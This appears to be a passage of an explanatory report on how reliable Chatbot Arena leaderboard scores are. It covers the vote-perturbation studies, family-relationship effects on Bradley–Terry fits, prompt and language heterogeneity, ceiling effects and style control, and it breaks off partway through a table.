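*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the approach to adding votes and reversing their outcomes. It tested seven datasets, five from AI evaluation and two from sport, and allowed changes to at most 5% of each. On the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, the leader changed after 5 deletions, 3 reversals or 9 additions. Huang and colleagues needed only 2 deletions. Both searches use approximations, so fewer changes might be enough.

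Oyarhoseini and colleagues then set a stricter target, requiring the lower-ranked model to overtake its neighbour by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across the datasets. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, the number of deletions rose from 2 to 19.

The ranking as a whole was much more stable than individual places in it. Thirty reversals, chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible, lowered Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 1 to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

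Removing a whole model changed the rankings far more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model on Chatbot Arena and all its battles, 6.2% of the data, 28 other models changed rank, some by as many as 10 places. Arena avoids this problem by keeping the battles of models it withdraws.

Neither study estimates how likely a published ranking is to be wrong. A worst-case deletion shows that a small group of votes decides the order of two models, and identifies those votes for inspection. This is useful when there is reason to suspect particular votes, for example because of vote rigging. The confidence interval and the random deletions are better evidence of whether a lead would survive another ordinary week of voting.

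### Errors that more votes do not reduce

Confidence intervals don't account for bias, an error that pushes votes in the same direction each time. If something unrelated to quality gives a model one extra percentage point of the vote, its score rises by about 7 points, however many votes it has. That would be more than the published margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 (High), which is ±4 points.

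Arena ran into this problem in May 2026, when it began counting votes from converted one-model chats. The extra votes narrowed the intervals, but Arena found that they had two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate its effect and remove it from the scores.

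Uneven matching is another source of bias. Sargent and colleagues point out that, without weights like Arena's to correct for it, the ranking can differ from the intended one "even with arbitrarily large samples".

The published intervals may understate even the random error. The bootstrap and the closed-form equation, in their usual forms, both treat votes as independent draws from one population. Huang and colleagues note that real votes often aren't, since the same person, or similar people, may judge many prompts. Twenty votes from one person with a fixed taste carry less information than twenty votes from strangers, but these methods count them the same.

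## Where one score per model misdescribes the votes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength, so Arena scores could predict some match-ups badly even with unlimited votes from independent voters. Those strengths fix the expected result of every pairing, whoever votes and whatever they ask. For any models A, B and C, A's odds of beating C must equal A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. In Arena's votes, this rule works well for most pairs of models but fails for closely related ones. A single ranking also hides differences between prompts, languages and voters.

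### Votes between close relatives

The economist Gérard Debreu described the problem in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between them compares only the few details that differ, so the better recording usually wins. When the listener compares either recording with a different kind of music, the choice depends mostly on taste. One recording can therefore clearly beat the other even though both do about equally well against everything else.

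AI companies release many near-copies of this kind, such as dated versions of one model or small and large models of one generation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the same effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the pairs by family relationship before looking at any votes, then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

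$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(\xi_A - \xi_B)$$

Bakshi and colleagues call k the decisiveness of a pair. When k is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When k is above 1, the votes are more lopsided than the two scores imply. They set k to 1 for pairs of unrelated models and estimated it for the other pairs, leaving out ties and then any pair with fewer than 50 remaining votes. They also repeated the estimate with ties counted as half-wins, as Arena counts them, and on a smaller set of votes from 2025.

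| Relationship | Example | Pairs, 2023–24 | k (95% interval) | k, ties as half-wins | k, 2025 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | GPT-4, March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Generations from one lab | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

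The factor k multiplies the score gap in points. A 50-point gap between two versions of a model would produce the votes expected from a 69-point gap, so the better version would win 60% of the time instead of 57%.

Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 untied battles against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of 105 and 73 points.

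A simpler check that doesn't involve fitting k gives a similar answer. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct result with the one implied by those opponents. Among unrelated models, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones on average, almost exactly what the product rule predicts. The figures were 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from one lab.

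Related models also tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions compared with 35% between unrelated models. As a result, k falls when ties count as half-wins, and the distortion in Arena's own scores is probably smaller than the headline multipliers would imply.

The 2025 data are weaker evidence, with 53 newer models and about a thirteenth as many votes. The three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but each one alone is uncertain. With the same 50-vote minimum, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37.

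It is also unclear why related models behave this way. One possible reason is that they write alike. In the 2025 votes, similarity of wording predicted decisiveness so well that knowing the models' families added almost nothing, but in the earlier votes family still helped. Another possible reason is that related models are strong and weak on the same prompts. Giving each model a separate score on each of 20 topics did not remove the effect, but topics that broad can contain very different prompts.

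Correcting for family relationships in the 2023–24 votes barely changed the leaderboard's order. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, and no two models from the same family swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so pairs of related models, which a single score per model misdescribes, have little influence on the scores.

### What more flexible models gain

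Another approach is to estimate from the votes which pairs are unusual. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fits 30 statistical models to 1.37 million Arena votes on 3,455 pairs. The two main additions it tests are tie terms, which let some AI models tie more often than others, and covariance terms, which let some match-ups be more predictable than others, much as k does.

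On the votes used for fitting, the additions helped a great deal. In one family of models, they cut the typical error in the predicted number of wins, losses and ties per pair from 77 to 18. Ameli and colleagues then fitted the models to 90% of the votes and predicted the rest:

| Terms added for each AI model | Typical error on held-out votes |
| --- | --- |
| None (one tie setting for all pairs) | 52.8 |
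| 10 tie terms | 32.7 |
| 10 tie terms and covariance | 32.0 |
| 20 tie terms | 53.0 |

Adding ten tie terms removed over a third of the error, and adding covariance barely helped. With 20 tie terms the gain disappeared, because the statistical model had 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs and was fitting noise. The choice of statistical model barely changed the rankings. Kendall's τ between any two of the 30 rankings was at least 0.96, and the top AI models kept their places.

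Bakshi and colleagues got a similar result when they compared their family correction with more flexible models, including one like that of Ameli and colleagues. Adding six parameters for family relationships reduced prediction error on held-out votes by about 0.1%, nearly all of it from predicting ties better. The more flexible models reduced the error by at most 0.02%.

These gains look small partly because most battles are close. Between related models, a 10% error in the log-odds typically changes the predicted win rate by about one percentage point. That barely affects the prediction of any one vote, but it can matter to a lab choosing between two versions.

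### When voters and prompts disagree

Equal scores can also come from opposite results on different kinds of prompt. Suppose half of the battles between models A and B are about coding and half are about writing:

| Prompts | Share of battles | A's share of the vote | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 50% | 70% | A leads by 147 |
| Writing | 50% | 30% | B leads by 147 |
| All | 100% | 50% | 0 |

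The Bradley–Terry fit gives the two models the same score. The zero gap is correct for all the battles combined but wrong by 147 points for every user. The pooled gap also depends on the mix of prompts. If coding rises from 50% to 60% of battles, A's share rises to 54%, giving it a 28-point lead, although neither model has changed. Arena's mix moved towards coding in 2026, when Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats.

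There is good evidence that rankings differ by subject. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, ranked 20 leading models separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, using Arena votes from 2025. Google's models came first in 13 categories, which had about two-thirds of the votes. OpenAI's came first in five, with a quarter of the votes, and DeepSeek's and Meta's each came first in one. Some of these first places are probably due to chance, since the smallest categories had only 2% of the votes each. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) also found large differences between categories, especially in areas such as data processing and mathematics.

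*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by Arena's own researchers, describes a system trained to estimate a separate set of scores for each prompt. The researchers used it to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best, and the router reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. If one ranking held for every prompt, a router could do no better than always using the top model. The result therefore suggests that model rankings vary predictably between prompts, though the size of the router's lead would be better evidence than its rank.

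The evidence that model rankings differ between languages is mixed. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 untied Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each language, language family, task and combination of these that had at least 50 votes. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. In the language-family rankings, each model in the overall top five was on average 5 to 14 places away from its overall rank.

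Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is "largely misleading", but several of their numbers don't support this. They calculate that 72% of untied votes cancel out, with each vote for A over B matched by one for B over A. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts about the same share. With a 100-point gap, A wins 64 votes in 100 and B wins 36, so 72 votes cancel even if every voter has the same tastes.

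They also say that a 50-point gap separated the top 50 models on Arena's website in May, and they convert that gap to a 53% chance of winning. The correct figure is 57%, because Arena's scale uses base 10 and they used base e. A few hundred direct battles would be enough to detect a gap of that size.

Moondra and colleagues' strongest claim is that score gaps are about a hundred times wider within language groups, which they take as a sign that speakers of one language largely agree. But a group with 50 votes has only about two battles per model, so many models will win or lose all their battles, and the fit then pushes their scores towards plus or minus infinity. The language groups did have wider gaps than random groups of votes, but this supports a real language effect only if the random groups were equally small. Another weakness, which they acknowledge, is that some groups never compared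 certain models even indirectly.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compared only English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, the four most common prompt languages in the same data. It lists pairs of models whose winner changes with the language. These are the most extreme cases from a large number of pairs, so some of the reversals will be due to chance. Still, the larger language groups make this a more reliable way to look for reversals.

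Rankings for individual users are even harder to estimate. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry and Elo rankings for each of 115 active Arena users. On average, the Bradley–Terry rankings had almost no correlation with the global ranking (0.04), while the Elo rankings had a moderate correlation (0.43). Both methods used the same votes, so the large difference suggests that the method matters as much as the users' tastes. For 57% of users, the Bradley–Terry ranking was statistically indistinguishable from a random order, which could mean that these users disagree with the majority or just that they cast too few votes.

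### Alternatives to a single ranking

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a small portfolio of rankings. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking gives the winner a high enough chance of winning, and choose rankings to cover as many votes as possible. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

This is much less impressive than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if just one of the five rankings gets it right. For any vote, either a ranking or its exact reverse gives the winner at least a 50% chance, even if all the voters flipped coins. One of the five-ranking portfolios consisted of Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. None of these comes from the four most common prompt languages, so they seem unlikely to describe five real groups of voters. A fairer test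 would choose a ranking from the prompt alone and use it to predict votes left out of the fitting.

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking but use it for a different purpose. In their example, 60% of users in one population rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In a second population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and everyone ranks f fourth. Every pairwise result is the same in both populations (60–40 for the model earlier in the alphabet), so a Bradley–Terry fit gives both the same scores. But a top three of a, b and c includes everyone's favourite in the second population, while in the first it leaves 40% of users with the three models they like least.

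To prevent this, they borrow a condition called local stability from the theory of committee elections. A top k is stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer some outside model to all k models in it. In the first population, the top three fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is 33%. Their method builds the ranking in rounds, each time adding models for users whom the earlier choices serve badly.

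They tested it on simulated users based on the 20 prompt categories. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and top five when users within a category had very similar tastes, and for the top five when their tastes varied moderately. It met the condition when tastes varied widely. The new methods met it in every case, which is better than their proof guarantees. For a full ranking, the proof limits the dissatisfied share to about 64/k, which is above 100% for a top ten and so rules out nothing.

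The main obstacle is the small number of votes per user. In one run, the method with the stronger guarantee used 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons. Arena's early visitors averaged fewer than three votes each. The simulation also treats each prompt category as a separate kind of user, but a real person may ask for help with both code and poems.

Both proposals consider which model each user prefers, but not how strongly. If 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, A wins the vote even though B may give more satisfaction overall. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines asking the same user to compare the same two models several times on one task. A user with a strong preference should pick the same model more consistently than a user with a weak one.

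### What this means for gaps between labs

The problem with close relatives has the least effect on comparisons between different companies' models. The product rule holds almost exactly for unrelated models, so this problem is not a reason to doubt the 39-point American lead over China or the smaller gaps between American labs. But when Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2025 votes for similarity between answers, some scores moved by up to 21 points, almost as much as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in March 2026. Most of these scores belonged to models whose answers were unlike the other models'.

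Single scores are a bigger problem for a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this comparison for 66 pairs of related models. With 3,000 votes against unrelated opponents, the win rate implied by ordinary scores was typically off by 2.7 percentage points, and nearly all of that error was bias that more votes would not remove. With 3,000 direct battles between the two versions, the error was 0.9 points. About 260 direct battles were enough to reduce the error to 3 points.

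A small overall gap between two companies' models can hide large gaps in the opposite direction on some kinds of prompts or in some languages. In Arena's early data, about 5% of conversations were in Chinese. Suppose the best Chinese model led by 100 points on those prompts. The best American model would then need a lead of only about 46 points on the rest to produce the overall gap of 39. The overall gap is therefore a poor guide to performance in a language with few votes. For a company choosing a model for customers in China, the relevant gap is the one on Chinese prompts, which could favor the Chinese model.

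## Ceiling effects: how far prompts and voters can tell strong models apart

Two models can have nearly equal Arena scores even if one gives the better answer every time their answers differ in quality. This happens when most prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, or when voters can't tell which answer is right. On an exam with a ceiling effect, all the strong students score close to 100%. Arena scores have no maximum, so the effect instead limits the gap between two models' scores.

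### How a few prompts can carry the whole gap

Suppose that only a share q of prompts separates models A and B, and that A wins a share p of the votes on those prompts. On all the others the two answers are equally good, and each vote is a coin flip. A's overall share of the votes is then

$$s = 0.5\,(1-q) + q\,p$$

and the score gap is 400 log₁₀(s/(1−s)), as before.

| Share of prompts that separate A and B (q) | A's vote share if p = 90% | Score gap | Largest possible gap (p = 100%) |
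| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | 382 | no limit |
| 50% | 70% | 147 | 191 |
| 25% | 60% | 70 | 89 |
| 10% | 54% | 28 | 35 |
| 5% | 52% | 14 | 17 |

A wins the same share of the separating prompts in every row, but its lead falls from 382 points to 14. If only 10% of prompts separate the models, A can't lead by more than 35 points, even if it wins every one of those prompts.

The formula treats the remaining prompts as fair coin flips, and small departures from an even split change the result a lot. If voters slightly prefer B's writing style and give it 55% of the votes on the other 90% of prompts, A gets 49.5% overall and trails by 3 points. Ties don't cause this problem, because a tie counts as half a win, which is also the average result of a coin flip.

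The share of prompts that separate two models, q, depends on which models are being compared. Suppose A leads B by 28 points and B leads C by 28. The Bradley–Terry model then gives A 58% of the votes against C. But if the same 10% of prompts separated every pair of models, A could get at most 55%, by winning all of those prompts and splitting the rest evenly. In practice, a much weaker model also fails on many everyday prompts, so q grows with the distance between the models and scores can keep rising from one generation to the next. The ceiling mostly compresses gaps between models of similar strength, which are the gaps people use to compare frontier labs.

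### Easy prompts and unchecked answers

q can be low because few prompts expose a difference between the models or because voters miss the difference. Let d be the share of prompts on which one answer is better, and v the chance that a voter notices. If voters guess when they miss the difference, q is d times v. An arena where 10% of prompts expose a difference and every voter notices it will produce the same scores as one where 40% do and only a quarter of voters notice, so we can't distinguish the two cases from votes alone.

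Greetings are an extreme example of easy prompts. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) noted in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* that many first-time visitors typed something like "hello", which is one reason Arena limits duplicate prompts.

The other cause is harder to filter out. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not be able to judge the replies well. Harder prompts raise d, but they can also lower v.

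### What voters notice

It is hard to tell how often voters check an answer before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a public log of 1.8 million battles. The log records the models, the vote, the time, the language and the length of the text, but not whether the voter looked anything up. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from comparing ordinary voters with experts.

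Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced a weaker model:

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Crowd and first expert agree | Crowd and second expert agree | The two experts agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 83% | 79% |

In the first set, the crowd agreed with the experts an average of about 14 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. In the second set, the average gap was only 1 point. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

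*VisionArena* (2024) repeated the exercise for prompts that include images, with PhD students as the experts. Leaving out ties, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. The comparison used only 100 battles, so chance could explain the 5-point difference.

Taken at face value, those two rates give a rough idea of v. If raters pick at random when they can't see which answer is better, two raters agree on every battle where both see the difference and on half of the rest. A rate of 77% then means that two experts both saw the difference in 54% of battles, and 72% means that a user and an expert both did so in 44%. The ordinary user would notice about four-fifths as many differences as the expert, so a lead of 147 points among experts would shrink modestly, to about 118 among users.

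*Style Over Substance* (2023) found a much larger loss. It had crowd workers and experts rate answers for accuracy, and converted the ratings into Elo scores. Based on the crowd workers' ratings, short, correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. An 8-point gap implies that the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. The experts were much better at finding the errors, though they also missed some. The crowd workers were judging answers to other people's questions, so they may have cared less than an Arena user who wants help with a real problem.

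Experts can also want different things from an answer than lay users do. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared human preferences with those of an AI judge on questions about diet and mental health. Lay users agreed with the judge 80% of the time in both fields, significantly more often than specialists did. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, it agreed less often with lay users (76%) and more often with specialists. This suggests that a crowd of lay voters would rank some models differently from a panel of dietitians, though it doesn't show who was right.

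Arena's factuality leaderboard is meant to correct for false claims that voters miss. For its launch, Arena labelled more than 2 million claims that models had made in real conversations, including over 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that it extracts claims that can be looked up on the web, checks each one with several verifiers, and gives the results a 25% weight alongside the human votes. The adjustment moves some models up and others down, which suggests that voters don't fully penalise false claims.

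The 25% figure is a judgment call, and Arena concedes that its checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. The method also doesn't address errors that a web search can't settle, such as a bad argument or a program that fails on unusual input.

### Ranking models on harder prompts

Another way to raise the ceiling is to count only votes on the prompts most likely to separate models. In May 2024, Li and colleagues had Llama 3 70B label more than a million Arena prompts against seven criteria, such as whether a prompt needs specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. About 20% of the prompts met at least six criteria, and the new Hard Prompts ranking used only the human votes on those.

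The change exposed at least one gap that the general ranking had hidden. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, ranked about level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general but fell well behind it on the hard ones.

The criteria describe the prompt, though, not whether models still differ on it. One example prompt that scored six asks for a step-by-step solution of an integral found in many calculus textbooks. It probably separated models in 2024, but every frontier model should now get it right. As models improve, a fixed definition of "hard" will let in more easy prompts.

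*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes Arena-Hard-Auto, a fixed test the same researchers built from the hard prompts. An AI judge compares models' answers to 500 selected prompts. The test could tell apart 87.4% of pairs of models, meaning that their confidence intervals did not overlap. This was a higher share than in Chatbot Arena, even with over a million human votes. The choice of prompts probably helped a great deal, but the judge could have helped too, since it is likely to be more consistent than thousands of different people. Both differed from Chatbot Arena, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

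MT-Bench, the older set of 80 questions, ranked models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 89.9%. But agreement dropped to 22.6% once the comparison accounted for statistical uncertainty. MT-Bench could separate strong models from weak ones, which is enough for a high correlation, but not strong models from each other.

### Arena Expert

Arena's expert board, which uses the hardest 5.5% of prompts, is its most direct test of whether everyday prompts hide differences. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares general and expert scores as of 1 December 2025, with style control applied, for 139 models that scored above 1,300. The clearest example is a pair of models that looked equal to the general public:

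| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1,460 | 1,545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 1,465 | 1,440 | −25 |

Grok led Claude by 5 points on general prompts, but Claude led by 105 on expert prompts. Claude's expected share of the votes between them rose from 49% to 65%.

LMArena calls the difference between a model's two scores its expert advantage. Each scale has an arbitrary zero, so any one model's advantage depends on how LMArena aligned the two scales, but the 110-point difference between Claude's advantage and Grok's doesn't depend on that alignment.

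A ceiling explains only part of this result. If Claude won 65% of the votes on the expert prompts and the models were level on everything else, Claude should have led the general ranking by about 6 points. It trailed by 5, so Grok would have led by about 11 points on the other 94.5% of prompts. Some of that lead could be sampling error. The rest would mean that the models were good at different things and the general ranking averaged out those differences.

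The averages by company also vary:

| Company | Models | Average expert advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 17 | +22 |
| Alibaba | 20 | +14 |
| xAI | 10 | +3 |
| DeepSeek | 10 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 26 | −3 |
| Google | 16 | −15 |

LMArena's commentary lists xAI among the companies with negative averages, but its separate figures for xAI's two types of model work out at +3.

These averages are a poor guide to the labs' current positions because they include old and small models. Google's average is low mainly because of Gemma, its family of small open-weight models, which lost 33 to 70 points on expert prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained 14 to 40, and Gemini 3 Pro gained 9. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 reasoning models gained 14 to 35 points, while the GPT-4 family lost 13 to 39.

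Thinking models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on expert prompts. Their median advantage was +15, against −9 for other models. Google's thinking models averaged +16 and its other models −29, while xAI's averaged +14 and −23. Extended reasoning should help most on hard questions, so a ceiling would produce this pattern. But Claude Opus 4.5 had an advantage more than 30 points larger without extended thinking than with it, and Grok 4.1 did worse with experts than the older Grok 4, which had an advantage of +22.

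LMArena ran this comparison on its own platform, with prompts it had selected, and had a commercial interest in showing that its new board worked. The headline pair is an extreme case, because Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest advantage of all 139 models.

Expert scores are also noisier. If votes divide in the same proportion as prompts, a model with 20,000 general votes has about 1,100 expert votes, and its margin of error grows from about ±5 points to about ±20. This noise can't explain a 105-point lead, but it spreads scores out even when the models are equally good. Wider gaps on the expert board therefore don't prove that it separates models better. A fairer test would check whether the ranking from half of the expert votes predicts the other half of the votes better than the general ranking does.

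LMArena attributes the wider gaps to expert users' higher standards. But it identifies experts by the difficulty of their prompts, so a student who pastes in an exam question counts as an expert, even though they may not be able to judge the answer.

### The flat top of the text board in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic released a series of models that landed at almost the same place on the text board. IT之家's weekly digests for 13 July, 7 September and 30 November give these scores:

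| Model | Added to the board | July | September | November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | February | 1,504 ±4 | 1,505 ±4 | 1,503 ±3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 1,505 ±8 | 1,507 ±5 | 1,504 ±4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | | 1,504 ±11 | 1,502 ±5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | | | 1,507 ±6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | | | 1,502 ±8 |

Sampling error is too small to hide a large improvement. By late November, Fable 5 had more than 45,000 votes and Opus 4.6 more than 84,000, and the interval for Fable 5's lead ran from about −4 to +6 points. Voters therefore chose Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 at most about 51% of the time. If Fable 5 won 90% of the votes on prompts that separated the two models and half the votes on the rest, those prompts made up no more than about 2% of the total.

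On other boards, the newer Claude models led. On the code board, where people build web pages and can try out the result, IT之家 listed Fable 5 at 1,629 points in September and Fable 5.1 at 1,762. With that gap, Fable 5.1 would be expected to win 68% of the votes against Fable 5, yet it was 3 points behind on the text board that same week. The entries may have used different reasoning settings, which could explain some of the difference. On the agent board in November, IT之家 listed Fable 5.2 at 27.4% and Opus 5.5 at 19.1% on Arena's measure of improvement, although Fable 5.2 was 5 points behind on text.

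Coding prompts did not separate the strongest models either, so easy chat prompts may not be the only reason these models score alike. In the coding ranking in IT之家's September digest, the top three were Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, both at 1,552, and Fable 5 at 1,551. This ranking is separate from the web-development one and seems to be a category of the text board, because each model has about a quarter of its text votes there.

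One likely reason is that chat users read the code, while code board users see whether the page works. If so, voters' ability to check the answer matters as much as the subject of the prompt. But code board prompts also call for larger pieces of work, and voters may reward attractive design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to check either.

The first of three other explanations is that Anthropic may have focused on coding and agents and barely changed everyday conversation, in which case the text board correctly showed no change. Google's results give this some support. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon reached 1,520 and 1,527 on the text board in November, so scores above those of the Claude models were possible, yet Carbon was 53 points behind Fable 5.2 on the code board. Voters could see a difference between the two companies' chat answers, in substance or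 in style. But Google's 24-point lead over Opus 4.6 is within the 35 points possible when 10% of prompts separate two models, so its rise rules out only an extremely low ceiling.

Changes in the votes are a second possible explanation for the flat top, but the converted one-model chats that Arena began counting in May make it harder to explain. Those chats have harder prompts and no ties, and both features should have widened any lead that the newer models had.

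A third possibility is a problem with the early Fable 5 votes. In July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It did not list the text board, so any problem with the model in June would still affect its text score. But Fable 5 had only 7,252 text votes by mid-July, 16% of its November total, so leaving out the early votes could hardly reveal a large lead.

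The most plausible reading combines the first explanation with a ceiling. Anthropic's progress went mostly into tasks that few people bring to a chat window, and those who do often can't judge the result by reading it. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 on the expert board would be a good check. An advantage as large as Claude Opus 4.5's over Grok 4.1, confined to those 5.5% of prompts, would move the text board by only about 6 points, about the smallest difference the November votes can detect.

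### Whether rising standards affect the scores

Voters may also have become harder to please, which could make strong new models look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only battles between models that did not change over the period, such as dated OpenAI versions or open-weight models, and tracked the verdicts on each pair month by month.

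For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether something other than the voters explained the rise. It persisted after they controlled for the language, difficulty and length of the prompts (1.57 points a month) and among easy English prompts alone (1.30). It also appeared among voters who returned over at least a month (1.90), and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. This is strong evidence that voters' standards rose, but subtle changes in what people asked could still play a part, because the log contains no prompt text. The log also identifies voters by network address, which several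 people can share.

As late as August 2024, many prompts were still hard enough to expose faults in the models' answers. A typical model on the site that month would have been expected to win 78% of the votes against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles, compared with 19.4% at the start. Models have improved a great deal since, and no similar figure exists for 2026.

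Voters did not get better at picking the stronger model as they became harsher. Among 2024 votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points over the whole period from January to August. The share had fallen by as much as 9 points in the first months of the data, but there were few votes then. If voters had been reading answers more closely and spotting more errors, the share would probably have risen.

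Rising standards can still affect a relative score, depending on how the ranking counts "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues count each one as half a win for each model in their ratings, as Arena's early code did. The vote share then follows the same formula as the one for prompts, with q replaced by the share of votes that pick a winner. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of those votes. If 70% of votes pick a winner, it leads by 83 rating points. If voters become pickier and only 55% do, the lead shrinks to 64, although neither model has changed. At the 2024 trend, that fall of 15 percentage points would take about seven and a half months for an unchanged pair.

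This could have contributed slightly to the flat top. By mid-July, Opus 4.6 had already collected 70% of the votes it had in November, while Fable 5 collected most of its votes later. If standards kept rising at the 2024 pace and Arena still counts rejections as half-wins, Fable 5's leads over other models would have shrunk by about a tenth relative to those of Opus 4.6, or 3 points on a 30-point lead. The votes from converted chats, which always have a winner, have the opposite effect.

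Chen and colleagues propose asking voters in every battle which answer is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. Forcing a choice on the first question would keep changes in voters' standards from affecting the score gap, and the second question would show how often even the better answer was unacceptable.

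## The effect of length, formatting, tone and position on votes

When voters can't tell which of two answers is more correct, features such as length, layout and tone are more likely to decide the vote. Labs tend to have a house style, so these effects can push all of a lab's scores in the same direction. Since 2024, Arena has tried to measure these effects and subtract them from its scores.

### How style control works

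LMSYS's *Does style matter* introduced style control in 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran Chatbot Arena. For each battle, the method measures the length of both answers and counts their headers, bold passages and lists. It then calculates a relative difference for each feature f:

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500 (a relative difference of 0.02), but 40 tokens is much longer than 20 (0.33). The method rescales these differences so that 1 means one standard deviation, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

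$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the rescaled difference in feature k and $\gamma_k$ is its effect on the vote. The regression estimates the effects and the models' strengths together. When two answers have the same length and formatting, every $z_k$ is zero and the predicted vote depends only on the models' strengths, so the adjusted scores predict votes between answers that match in style.

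The regression can separate the effect of length from model strength because the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. If the model wins more often when it writes more, the regression attributes the difference to length.

| Feature | Effect (γ) | In points, per standard deviation | Effect if length is left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
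| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

When two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer should get 56% of the votes. Formatting effects look much larger when the regression leaves out length, because long answers usually contain more lists and headings.

The five models that moved most in the overall ranking were:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
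| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
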